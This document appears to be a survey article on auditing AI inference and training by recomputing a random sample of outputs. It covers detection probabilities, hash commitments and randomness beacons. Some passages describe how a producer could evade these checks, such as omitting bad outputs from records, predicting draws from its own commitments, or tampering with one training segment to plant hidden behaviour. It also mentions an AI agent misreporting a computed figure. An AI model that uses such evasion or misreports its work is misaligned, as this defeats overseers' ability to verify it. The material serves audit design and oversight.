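# Spot auditing AI outputs by deterministic recomputation

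## What a spot audit is and what recomputation can show

A spot audit is a check of a random sample of an AI system's outputs, from which the auditor infers something about all of them. If an output is the result of a computation, the auditor can check it by recomputation, which means rerunning the recorded computation on the same inputs and seeing whether it gives the reported result. This works best when the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and settings always give the same result. The producer is the company, service or AI agent that made the outputs. The auditor is whoever draws the sample and reruns it, such as a customer or a separate team inside the producer's company.

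Sampling is appealing because AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes this problem in software, where a system writes thousands of lines of code in minutes, human reviewers cannot keep up, and the code often ships anyway. Murray is reporting on an economic model by Christian Catalini of MIT and two co-authors, who attribute the problem to work becoming cheap to produce but not to judge. A firm can have another AI system judge the work, but if the two systems share assumptions, they may also make the same mistakes. Rerunning a computation requires no judgement about the work, so it is easy to automate but limited in what it can establish.

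### Two failures in 2025

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two recent cases as reasons to check inference (running a trained model to produce outputs).

One concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Users began to complain of poor answers in early August 2025, and the company opened an investigation only late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models. The earliest, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change in traffic handling on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong place. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The last sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word altogether.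 (Karvonen and colleagues run these two together as one bug.)

Anthropic had benchmarks and its engineers made spot checks, but these evaluations missed the damage, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Rerunning a request on a correctly configured server tests only whether the service produced the words this model should have produced, not how good they are, so it can reveal a mistake even if the model recovers a sentence later. With 0.8% of requests affected, an auditor would still have needed to sample a few hundred to be fairly sure of catching even one.

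The other case concerns Kimi K2, a model whose weights (its learned numbers) the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases for free, so any vendor can sell access to it. The vendors' copies behaved differently. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot sent 4,000 test requests to each vendor and noted when the model responded with a tool call, a request to run an outside program such as a search. It then scored how closely each vendor's tool calls coincided with those of Moonshot's own service. In the results of 15 November 2025 for one version of K2, Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%, both below the 80% minimum. Four other vendors met the minimum, but more than a quarter of their tool calls broke the required format.

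Much of this looks like honest error. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces tool-calling problems on vLLM, a widely used serving program, to outdated chat templates, which format a conversation before the model reads it. Customers cannot see these settings or templates, so when they get worse answers, they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in how the vendor runs it. Moonshot's test is also imprecise. Its own service averaged only 84% on repeat runs, so a vendor with a small fault could easily score as well as one with none.

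### The two settings and their vocabulary

Spot audits by recomputation come up in two settings. In the provider setting, a company claims to have run a given model for every request, at a stated numerical precision and with stated settings. The customer sees only the answer and the charge, and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why they might doubt the claim. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or using coarser arithmetic, and it can earn more by billing for more hidden reasoning text than the model produced.

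In the agent setting, an AI agent (a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) reports figures or provides code that someone else can run. For example, it might report the average of a column in a data file and include the script that computed it. The auditor reruns the script and does not need to rerun the model.

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score called a logit for every token it knows, with higher scores for likelier tokens. A sampling procedure then picks one token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different text. The randomness comes from a program that generates a series of "random" numbers from a starting number called the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same series.

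According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern serving programs add a number generated from the seed to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 4.1 and "dog" 3.8, and the seed yields 0.2 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The totals are 4.3 and 4.7, so the model writes "dog". Anyone with the same logits and seed will also get "dog", so an auditor can check sampled text by recomputing it. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the auditor's copy used the producer's seed.

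A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A producer that publishes the hash of a record has made a commitment, because it can no longer alter the record unnoticed. Guo and colleagues write the usual form of a commitment as c = Hash(m‖r), where m is the record and r is a random string joined to it. The random string keeps the contents private, since without it an outsider could hash likely guesses and look for a match.

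### One audit in five steps

Take a provider that answered a million requests in a day, and an auditor who can afford to rerun 500 of them.

1. The producer records what a rerun needs. For each request that means the prompt, the output, the model version, the settings and the seed. An agent would record the data file, the script, the software versions and the figure it reported.
2. The producer commits to the whole day's record by publishing its hash.
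3. The auditor draws 500 entries at random. The producer opens them, and the auditor confirms that they agree with the commitment.
4. The auditor recomputes each one, by running a trusted copy of the model on the recorded prompt with the recorded settings and seed, or by running the agent's script on the recorded data.
5. The auditor compares the new result with the old. If they differ by more than the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match, the auditor flags the output as bad.

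The producer must commit before it learns of the draw. Otherwise, it could run a cheap model all day, redo only the 500 chosen requests properly, and hand over a clean record. Guo and colleagues protect the draw differently, by having the auditor pose as an ordinary customer so that the provider cannot tell which requests will be checked.

The tolerance is needed because the same model may round arithmetic differently on two kinds of chip, and a tiny difference in a logit can change which token is chosen. A script that counts the rows in a table needs no tolerance.

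If all 500 match, the auditor has evidence that the failure share (the fraction of the million outputs that would fail a perfect check) is small. How small a share the auditor can infer depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of outputs.

### What a match settles

Recomputing a sample of an AI system's outputs can show someone who relies on them whether, for that sample, the producer ran the stated computation and reported the results faithfully. It does not show whether the answers are true or any good.

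An agent might make up an average without running its script, or it might run the script, get 4.2 and write 4.7 in its summary. Rerunning the script exposes both errors because the reported figure doesn't match the script's output, though the auditor may not be able to tell which error occurred.

A match is stronger evidence that the reported output is correct than that the contractor did the claimed computation. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) give the example of a contractor hired to check radio telescope data for signs of alien life, who can answer "no" without looking and will nearly always be right. They propose requiring the contractor to also return a hash of all the intermediate results, which is hard to produce without doing the work. The problem is milder with language models. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model with a minor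 misconfiguration often still produces more than 95% of the tokens that the correct one would, so a short matching passage is weak evidence that the model was configured correctly, and the auditor has to pool evidence over many tokens.

Recomputation does not show whether an output is true. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it replies "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The auditor reruns the model with the same prompt and seed, gets "Sydney" again and passes the output, because the provider ran the model it advertised and delivered what the model wrote. Stricter checks have the same gap. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, recalls aircraft collision-avoidance software that came with a mathematical proof of correctness, but the proof held only for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and the same altitude, conditions in which the software would rarely be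 needed.

A mismatch does not show that an answer is bad. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered the model Llama 3.1 8B, asking for the most probable token at every step so that no seed was needed, and replayed the answers on their own copy of the model. Groq's outputs stayed close to the reference. SiliconFlow's differed by about as much as its advertised reduced precision would explain. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Those services ran a different specification from the auditor's, and their answers may have been just as useful.

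### From factory inspection to outsourced computing

The statistical half of the method comes from manufacturing. H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig developed it for the Bell telephone system in the 1920s and described it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Their later tables, in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), give the number of pieces to inspect from a lot, a batch made under the same conditions, and the number of defects to allow. For a lot of 1,000, one plan is to inspect 170 pieces at random and accept the lot if no more than two are defective. Under this plan, a lot with 3% defective pieces has a one in ten chance of being accepted. Their "fraction defective" is the same quantity as the failure share. Dodge and Romig acknowledged that a buyer who samples gives up the assurance that each piece is sound, and they doubted that sampling suited characteristics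 vital to a product's function where full inspection was feasible.

The problem arose in computing when projects began sending work to strangers' machines. SETI@home, which started in 1999, used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Biersdorfer reported in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (2001) that some volunteers falsified results to climb a public ranking. They affected fewer than 1% of the work units, yet the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half of its resources went into catching them. The project eventually processed every piece of data several times and compared the results, so it rechecked all of the work rather than a sample.

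Later schemes needed less computation. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed planting items with known answers in the work to stop paid participants from claiming credit for work they had not done. A participant who fails to report the planted items has skipped some of the work. Anderson objected that this shows only that the computer did the work, not that the answer it sent back is correct.

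*Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) combined sampling with commitment in a scheme that already has the five steps. The participant commits to all its results through a tree of hashes, which lets it open any single result later without sending the rest. The supervisor then picks a random sample and recomputes it. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, tried this on software that scores how well two molecules fit together. The supervisor recomputed 1,000 of 10 billion scores, and the participant sent 0.53 megabytes, where plain sampling would have taken 20 gigabytes. Belenkiy and colleagues added fines for wrong answers. They also added a condition that matters a good deal for AI, which is that the supervisor can check a result only if the computation is deterministic, so it has to supply the seed for a job that uses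 randomness.

Language models make that condition hard to meet, because two machines given the same seed can still round differently. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a workshop held in May 2026, lists recomputation among several ways to show which model a company is running, along with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs of individual outputs. It names irreproducible results as a key difficulty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper released the following month, shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions, which an auditor can predict and reproduce exactly by simulating the chip in software.

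## How sample size and sampling rate set the chance of detection

An auditor who reruns a sample of outputs can miss a problem because the sample contains no bad outputs or because the check passes a bad one. If the check is perfect, the chance of detection is the chance that the sample contains at least one bad output.

### The chance of drawing at least one bad output

Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and an auditor reruns 300 of them at random. If 1% of the answers are bad, each sampled answer has a 99% chance of being good, so the chance that all 300 are good is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer.

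For any failure share p and sample size n, the same reasoning gives

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The same 300 reruns are much less likely to catch rarer failures. If 0.1% of the day's answers are bad, which is still 1,000 answers, the chance of detection falls to 26%. If 0.01% are bad, or 100 answers, it falls to 3%.

The formula holds no matter when the failures happen. If one faulty server produced all the bad answers within a single hour, a random sample from the whole day would be just as likely to catch them as if they were spread out, because the auditor chooses the sample at random. An auditor who always reran the first 300 answers after midnight could miss them all.

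Strictly, the formula describes an auditor who might draw the same answer twice. A real auditor would not bother to rerun an answer twice, and each good answer that leaves the pool makes the rest of the pool very slightly worse. With N outputs in total, of which f are bad, the exact probability is

detection probability = 1 − (N − f)/N × (N − f − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − f − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

*Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2007) gives an election example in which 100 of 500 precincts have miscounts and officials recount the paper ballots by hand in 20 precincts chosen at random. The chance of missing every miscount is 400/500 × 399/499 × … × 381/481, or 1.05%. The simpler formula gives 0.8^20, or 1.15%. The two results differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, even with so few precincts.

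With a million outputs, the difference is negligible. After 299 good draws, 10,000 of the remaining 999,701 outputs are bad, so the last draw has a 1.0003% chance of hitting one instead of 1%. The total number of outputs affects the result only by changing how much this chance rises as good outputs are removed. If 1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 300 has a 97.2% chance of detecting the problem when there are 1,000 outputs, 95.3% when there are 10,000, and 95.1% when there are 100,000, a million or a billion. The simple formula never overstates the chance of detection.

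Ateniese, Burns and colleagues apply the same result to cloud storage in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. A customer checks whether a server still holds a file by asking it to prove that it has certain random blocks. If the server has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking about 460 blocks detects this more than 99% of the time, and the same number is enough for a far larger file with 1% corrupted. The paper also gives limits on the exact probability of detection when n blocks are checked in a file of N blocks, f of them bad. The lower limit is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p = f/N. The upper limit replaces p with f/(N − n + 1), which is the share of bad blocks just before the last draw if none has been drawn yet. In the 10,000-block example, the limits are 99.0% and 99.2%.

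Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation when they check a store of material for at least one defective item. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses an approximate formula for the number of items to inspect. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact formula reduces that number by at most three in the cases that matter for safeguards.

### How many outputs to audit

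An auditor usually starts from the other end, with a detection probability C in mind, and wants to know how many outputs to rerun. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure share p | Sample size for 95% detection | Sample size for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
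| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the sample size is about 3/p for 95% detection and 4.6/p for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more reruns, while looking for failures that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many. To reach 95% detection against a failure share of 0.01%, the auditor in the running example would have to increase reruns from 300 a day to almost 30,000, or 3% of everything the provider produces.

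The auditor doesn't know the true failure share beforehand, so somebody has to set p to the smallest share the auditor does not want to miss. Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because swapping in a cheaper model for only a few requests saves almost nothing. According to the table, 29 checks with no failures would then be enough.

Election auditors don't have to assume a value for p, because they can work out from the winning margin how much error would change the result. McCarthy and colleagues consider a race that ended 60% to 40% across 500 equal precincts, and suppose that a shift of more than 20 percentage points in any one precinct would arouse suspicion by itself. Changing the winner without such a shift would require miscounts in at least half the precincts, and a recount of seven random precincts would have a more than 99% chance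 of finding at least one of them. In a very close race, miscounts in a few precincts could change the result, so a full recount may be necessary. An AI customer rarely has anything as definite as a vote margin to work from, so the choice of p is more of a judgement.

If the check flags only a fraction d of the bad outputs in the sample, p × d replaces p in the formula. Guo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check flags only 1% of the affected answers. The auditor then needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of detection, the same number as with a perfect check and a failure share of 0.1%.

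### Setting a sampling rate instead

Many audit rules give a percentage instead of a number, such as "recheck 1% of everything". For these it is easier to start from the bad outputs. At a sampling rate r, each bad output has a chance r of landing in the sample and a chance 1 − r of escaping. If there are f bad outputs, the chance that they all escape is about (1 − r)^f, so

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^f

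| Sampling rate r | 1 bad output | 10 bad outputs | 100 bad outputs | 1,000 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | >99.99% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | >99.99% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | >99.99% | >99.99% |

The chance of catching a single bad output is at most the sampling rate. When there are more, the chance of catching at least one depends on r × f, the number of bad outputs that the auditor can expect to find in the sample. An expected number of one gives a detection probability of about 63%, whether it comes from 100 bad outputs at a rate of 1% or 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. An expected number of three gives about 95%, which is the 3/p rule again, because r × f equals n × p.

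*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning, in which a cloud company trains an existing model further on a customer's data. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and recomputes a sample of them inside a protected part of a processor. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad and the customer samples 1% of all blocks, Jin and colleagues put the detection probability at about 65%. Ten draws, each with a 10% chance of hitting a bad block, give 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. If each block instead has a 1% chance of being sampled, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 bad blocks is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%.

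The two formulas give slightly different results because the rate formula assumes the auditor decides at random, separately for each block, whether to check it. That auditor checks ten blocks on average but might check five or fifteen, and a smaller sample lowers the chance of detection by more than an equally larger one raises it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives both formulas for a training run of 200 steps. Drawing exactly ten steps detects the problem 22.8% of the time if five steps are bad and 40.9% if ten are. Including each step with a probability of 5% would give 22.6% and 40.1%. An auditor can use either formula for planning.

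### Why a fixed count and a fixed rate answer different questions

A fixed sample size and a fixed sampling rate have different effects when the volume of output changes. An auditor who always draws 300 outputs tests whether the share of failures exceeds some level, and the test is about equally sensitive for a small service and a huge one. Always drawing 1% instead controls how many bad outputs can go undetected.

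McCarthy and colleagues argued against bills that would have required recounts of between 2% and 10% of precincts. A fixed percentage recounts too few precincts in small districts and more than necessary in large ones. Suppose that 8% of precincts have miscounts. A recount of 60 precincts has at least a 99% chance of including one of them, however many precincts there are. In a district of 100 precincts, a 10% recount covers only ten and has less than a 60% chance of including one. In a district of 1,000, it covers 100, and the 40 recounts beyond the first 60 add almost nothing to the chance of detection.

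That argument is good if the harm depends on the share of bad items, as in an election, but weaker if each bad output does its own damage, as a wrong payment or dose would. At a fixed sampling rate r, an average of 1/r bad outputs occur up to and including the first one the auditor draws, whatever the failure share. That average is 100 at a rate of 1%, and about 3,300 in the running example, where 300 reruns out of a million is a rate of 0.03%. If the provider's traffic doubled and the auditor still reran only 300 outputs, the audit would be just as sensitive to a given failure share but only about half as likely to catch a given small number of bad answers.

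An auditor also can't judge a sampling rate without knowing how many items a given kind of cheating would spoil. Jin and colleagues calculate this for several attacks on the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. A provider that skips half the training steps spoils half of all blocks, and a 5% sample has a 99.3% chance of exposing it. A provider that alters 10% of the model's weights at one point in training may spoil only one block. Recomputing half of all the blocks would then give the customer only an even chance of finding it.

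How the auditor divides the work matters for the same reason. Those even odds assume blocks of four layers. With blocks of two layers, the same alteration has to touch two blocks, and a 50% sample finds at least one of them about 75% of the time. Smaller blocks also slow the customer's training, because the provider has to record more. Jin and colleagues measured an overhead of 21% for blocks of four layers by eight steps and 36% for blocks of two layers by four steps.

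Sometimes the auditor has to recompute more than the items drawn, which raises the chance of detection. In the system that Xia and colleagues built, the provider saves a full copy of the training state every few steps. To check one step, an auditor must restart from the last saved copy and rerun everything in between. With five bad steps out of 200 and a saved copy every five steps, ten random draws land directly on a bad step 22.8% of the time. In their test runs with skipped updates, however, the stretches that the auditor reran would have included a bad step 55% of the time.

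### Auditing day after day

If a fault persists, the chance of detecting it grows with each day's reruns. After D days of n reruns each, the detection probability is 1 − (1 − p)^(nD). With 300 reruns a day and a failure share of 0.1%, this probability is 26% after the first day and 95% after ten days. With a failure share of 0.01%, it passes 50% on day 24 and 95% on day 100, by which time the provider has sent out 10,000 bad answers.

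At the initial 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing bug, 300 random reruns a day would have had a 91% chance of including a misrouted request on the first day and a 99% chance by the end of the second. These percentages don't include the chance that the rerun would have differed enough from the original answer to raise a flag.

The chance of detection grows slowly when each audit checks only a small part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the computation behind an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks. The provider always proves that the first and last chunks are correct, and does the same for three of the other 161, chosen at random. These are cryptographic proofs, so nobody reruns the chunks, but the sampling arithmetic is the same. If one of the 161 chunks is bad, it has a 3/161 chance of being selected in each audit, or 1.9%. It takes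 37 audits to reach a 50% chance of catching it and 160 to reach 95%.

Those figures assume that the same fault is present each time and that every audit makes a fresh draw, but neither is guaranteed. A provider that tampers with only one answer faces one draw, with its 1.9% chance of detection, and later audits of other answers don't raise that chance. To save money, Lim and Yong's system can also pack a dozen customers' requests into one computation and prove the same few chunks for all of them. They point out that this is one audit, and counting it as twelve would greatly overstate the chance of catching the provider.

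### Predicted and measured detection

The formulas are simple probability, so in practice they can fail only if the draw isn't random or the check passes something it should flag. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real training runs. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and the scheme requires a scientist who trains a model to commit to copies of the weights saved along the way. A second scientist, acting as the auditor, divides the run into segments of 50 steps, draws ten at random, and reruns each from its saved starting point. The auditor then measures how far the new end weights are from the committed ones, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment.

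The simulated cheat trains honestly for the first part of the run, then stops and fabricates the rest of the record. For each skipped segment, it submits its last genuine weights as both the start and the end. When the auditor reruns such a segment, the weights change, but the recorded weights don't, so the measured error is 1. The auditor's tolerance never exceeded 0.84, so every wholly fabricated segment that the auditor drew failed.

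A cheat who fabricates 10% of the run should therefore pass at most 0.9^10 of the time, or 35%. The limit falls to 3% when 30% of the run is fabricated and 0.1% when half is. Nguyen and colleagues tested 45 fabricated runs at each level on each of three small models, which sorted particle collisions, told cats from dogs, and compressed and rebuilt images of handwritten digits. With 10% fabricated, between 31% and 49% of runs passed, depending on the model. With 30% fabricated, one or two of the 45 runs passed (2% to 4%), and with half fabricated, none did.

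The 49% came from the cat-and-dog model, where 22 of the 45 runs passed. Its runs had only 83 segments each, so the exact formula for sampling without replacement puts the expected pass rate even lower, at 30%. Because the random draws could be reproduced, Nguyen and colleagues could trace each pass. In 21 of the 22, all ten draws missed the fabricated segments. If the draws were independent, at least that many such runs would occur in a group of 45 a little over 1% of the time, which is unusual but not alarming in an experiment with nine such groups.

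The last of the 22 passed for a different reason. The auditor had drawn the one segment in which the training stopped partway. The cheat had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58 instead of 1, below that model's tolerance of 0.65. The formula doesn't account for this case, because it treats every segment as either good or bad and assumes that the check always distinguishes them.

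Forty-five runs are too few to test a predicted pass rate as small as 0.1%, so catching every half-fabricated run shows only that the true pass rate is low. Simulation can test the arithmetic much more precisely, though not the check itself. Xia and colleagues simulated 20,000 audits in a case where the formula predicts a detection rate of 39.50%, and got 39.57%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested three statistical detectors for fabrication on the scientist's reported training statistics, without rerunning anything. The detectors did barely better than chance, because the cheat had copied the figures from its own genuine training. Recomputation caught the cheats, and recomputing more segments would have caught more of them. To catch 95% of the runs with 10% fabricated, the auditor would need to recompute 29 segments instead of ten, as in the table of sample sizes, which would take one to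 four seconds of computing per run.

A scientist who tampered with a single segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, would be much harder to catch. Ten draws would include that segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time, depending on how many segments the run had. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version of their scheme that reveals the draws gradually during training. In that version, a scientist who has seen all ten draws can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught.

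## Recording the outputs and choosing which to check

The detection formulas assume that the auditor can rerun any output and that the producer cannot predict which outputs the auditor will select. Both assumptions depend on what the producer records and when.

### What the record must hold

For a language model's answer, the record needs the prompt, the answer, the settings, the random seed and the model version, which the model's name alone does not identify. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a marketplace where owners of home graphics cards run models for strangers. Before sending out a job, the marketplace signs a description of it that includes a hash of the model's weights, the versions of the serving program and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the settings for choosing words, and a hash of the prompt. When the job is done, the marketplace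 and the worker that ran it both sign a receipt that contains a hash of the answer.

The public record in this design holds only hashes. A hash can show whether a prompt was changed, but nobody can recover the text from it, so the service has to keep the prompts themselves until the audit period ends.

Training runs need a longer record. According to Xia and colleagues, an auditor who restarts a run needs a saved copy of the weights, the running averages that the training procedure keeps, the position in the data and in the training schedule, and the state of the random number generator. Their record has ten fields for each step, and they tested leaving some out. Someone could swap the base model unnoticed if the record lacked the hash of the agreed specification, and the audit accepted data that the client had never agreed to when the hash of the step's data was missing.

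### Outputs that never reach the record

The auditor draws the sample from the record, so an output missing from the record can never be checked. In the earlier example, where 1% of a million daily answers are bad, 300 random reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer. If the provider leaves the bad answers out of the record, every rerun will match, no matter how many the auditor does.

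Cryptography does not by itself ensure that an auditor receives a complete record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an AI agent calls should sign a receipt for each call and publish it in a public log, so that neither the agent nor its operator writes the record. An auditor can verify that the log contains a given receipt. But if the log's operator hands over only ten of twenty receipts, each of the ten still passes every check.

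Figuera suggests three remedies. The log's operator can sign a statement that its list is complete up to a certain point, the agent's owner can download the whole log and search it, or the services can send each receipt to several independent logs. None of these helps if the agent acts without calling a service that issues receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that no service issues them yet.

A stronger test compares the record with a list that someone else keeps. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to bills for agents that reach models through a broker. When the broker passes a call to a model provider, both sign a note of the handover, which either can give to the auditor. Each note must match exactly one entry in the bill. If the broker omitted one call and billed another twice, the bill would have the right number of entries, each for a real call,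 but the matching would fail. The test covers only calls for which someone submits a note, so the broker and provider could still hide a call if neither submitted the note.

Within one agent's session, the program that runs the agent can keep the list. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has this program issue exactly one receipt per tool call. A reported call without a receipt is invented, and a receipt missing from the agent's report points to an omitted call. Figuera objects that the operator controls the program, so these receipts guard against the agent's mistakes but not against a dishonest operator.

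Customers can also check their own entries. In Lin and Zhang's marketplace, the customer keeps a copy of the signed job description, and every accepted job must end in a receipt or a cancellation record. A job with neither goes to dispute. An auditor who has no list of the requests can send its own and look for them in the record. If the producer leaves out 1% of requests and can't tell which are the auditor's, an auditor who sends 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

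### One fingerprint for many records

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single entry in a day's record without the whole file, which the auditor would need if the producer had published one hash of that file. To build the tree, the producer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left. The producer publishes this last hash, called the root, as the commitment to the day's record.

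With eight records, the producer opens record 3 by sending it with three hashes, one each for record 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the other hashes in order, and checks that this gives the published root, since a different record 3 would give a different root.

Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to an opening, so opening one record out of a million takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes, and opening 500 records takes at most 320 kilobytes on top of the records themselves.

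Newer trees replace these hashes with short algebraic proofs. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) compares Merkle trees with these newer types, using trees that join 64 branches at each point instead of two. The Merkle tree was the fastest to build. A Verkle tree, one of the newer types, took about a hundred times as long for 16.8 million entries. Checking took about 17 seconds with the Merkle tree, 63 milliseconds with the Verkle tree and 12 milliseconds with the paper's own design. The wide branching puts the Merkle tree at a disadvantage because an opening must include the other 63 hashes at each of four levels, or 252 in all, whereas an ordinary two-branch tree over the same entries would need 24.

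*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compact record called a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which each result switches on a few. The auditor recomputes a result and checks whether its bits are on. This requires no extra hashes, but the bits may be on by chance, so the auditor first measures the false-match rate using random values. A false-match rate of 1% limits the per-item detection rate (d) to 99%.

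### Drawing after the producer has committed

The producer has to commit to everything before anyone draws the sample, and the draw has to use randomness the producer could not foresee. Preferably, the auditor can't choose the sample freely either, since a biased auditor could spare a favoured producer.

A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new, unpredictable number at regular intervals, meets both needs. In Xia and colleagues' design, the two sides fix the sampling rule and the sample size before training starts. The producer later publishes the root, and the auditor acknowledges it. Hashing the next beacon number together with the record's final hash then gives the seed for the draw. Their prototype used locally generated random numbers instead of a beacon.

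In Lin and Zhang's scheme, each job description specifies in advance which beacon number will decide whether the auditor reruns the job. Once the receipt is in the log and the beacon number is public, anyone can hash the two together and interpret the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the published sampling rate, the auditor must rerun the job. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the marketplace audited the jobs it should have and no others. Because each job's draw is independent, the formula for a sampling rate applies.

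*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits a model across machines owned by different people and has other machines check the work. A scheduler makes the random choices with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to turn a given input into a random-looking number and a proof that lets anyone confirm the number. Each input gives only one number, so the scheduler can't choose among several.

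VeriLLM uses this function first to select, for each request, which machine in each group does the work and which ones check it, and then to catch checkers that approve work without examining it. Each checker reruns its part of the model and posts the Merkle root of the internal numbers it got. The scheduler draws positions in the list of numbers only after the roots are posted, and the checker has to open the numbers at those positions. The posted roots are part of the function's input, so the positions depend on them. If a share α of the numbers is wrong and every wrong number fails the comparison, the chance that n random positions all pass is at most (1 − α)^n, the same formula as for whole outputs. The scheduler learns the role assignments before anyone else, so that part of the scheme relies on it not revealing them to a worker early.

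### Sampled Layerwise Proofs

Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs method applies the same order within a single answer, using cryptographic proofs instead of reruns.

The provider first registers the model by committing to its weights. For each request, it runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, 163 of them for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each chunk receives numbers from the previous one and passes numbers to the next. The provider commits to the numbers at every boundary, even around chunks that nobody will check. Neighbouring chunks share a single commitment to the numbers passed between them, so the provider can't claim one value as the output of a chunk and another as the input of the next.

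The draw selects three interior chunks only after this. The provider must prove those three, and it always proves the first and last chunks too. The first chunk ties the computation to the customer's prompt, and the last ties it to the delivered answer. Without them, a valid proof could belong to some other request. They don't show that the middle is correct, because the last chunk can be a correct computation on numbers that were already wrong. The auditor independently works out which chunks should have proofs and rejects proofs for any other set.

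The earlier figures assume that one fixed chunk among the 161 interior ones is bad and that each audit draws only three chunks. Each audit then has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of finding the bad chunk, and 95% detection takes 160 independent audits. Drawing 20 chunks would raise the chance per audit to 12.4%, or to about 66% for finding at least one bad chunk if there were eight. Keeping the damage to one chunk may also be difficult. Inventing the numbers at a single boundary between otherwise honestly computed chunks makes both chunks wrong, which nearly doubles the chance of detection with three draws, to 3.7%.

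If the draw is computed from a hash of the provider's own commitments alone, the provider can compute it in private before submitting anything and learn the sample while it can still change the record. Lim and Yong tested this weakness on GPT-2, a small older model, and found that getting around the check took only milliseconds of computing. The method is simpler because it needs no beacon or waiting, but the provider can exploit it even though the draw looks random and anyone can check it afterwards. The same caution applies to part of the security analysis in *VeriLLM*, which derives its positions from a hash of the posted roots alone.

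Lim and Yong therefore require the auditor or a beacon to supply the random number after an outside service has accepted exactly one record for the request. A retry must not produce a new random number. If the provider does not respond after seeing the number, the service must log a missed deadline, because otherwise the provider could avoid failing the check by refusing to answer. Their software accepts an outside random number, but they did not build the service, and they measured performance with random numbers computed from the provider's own commitments.

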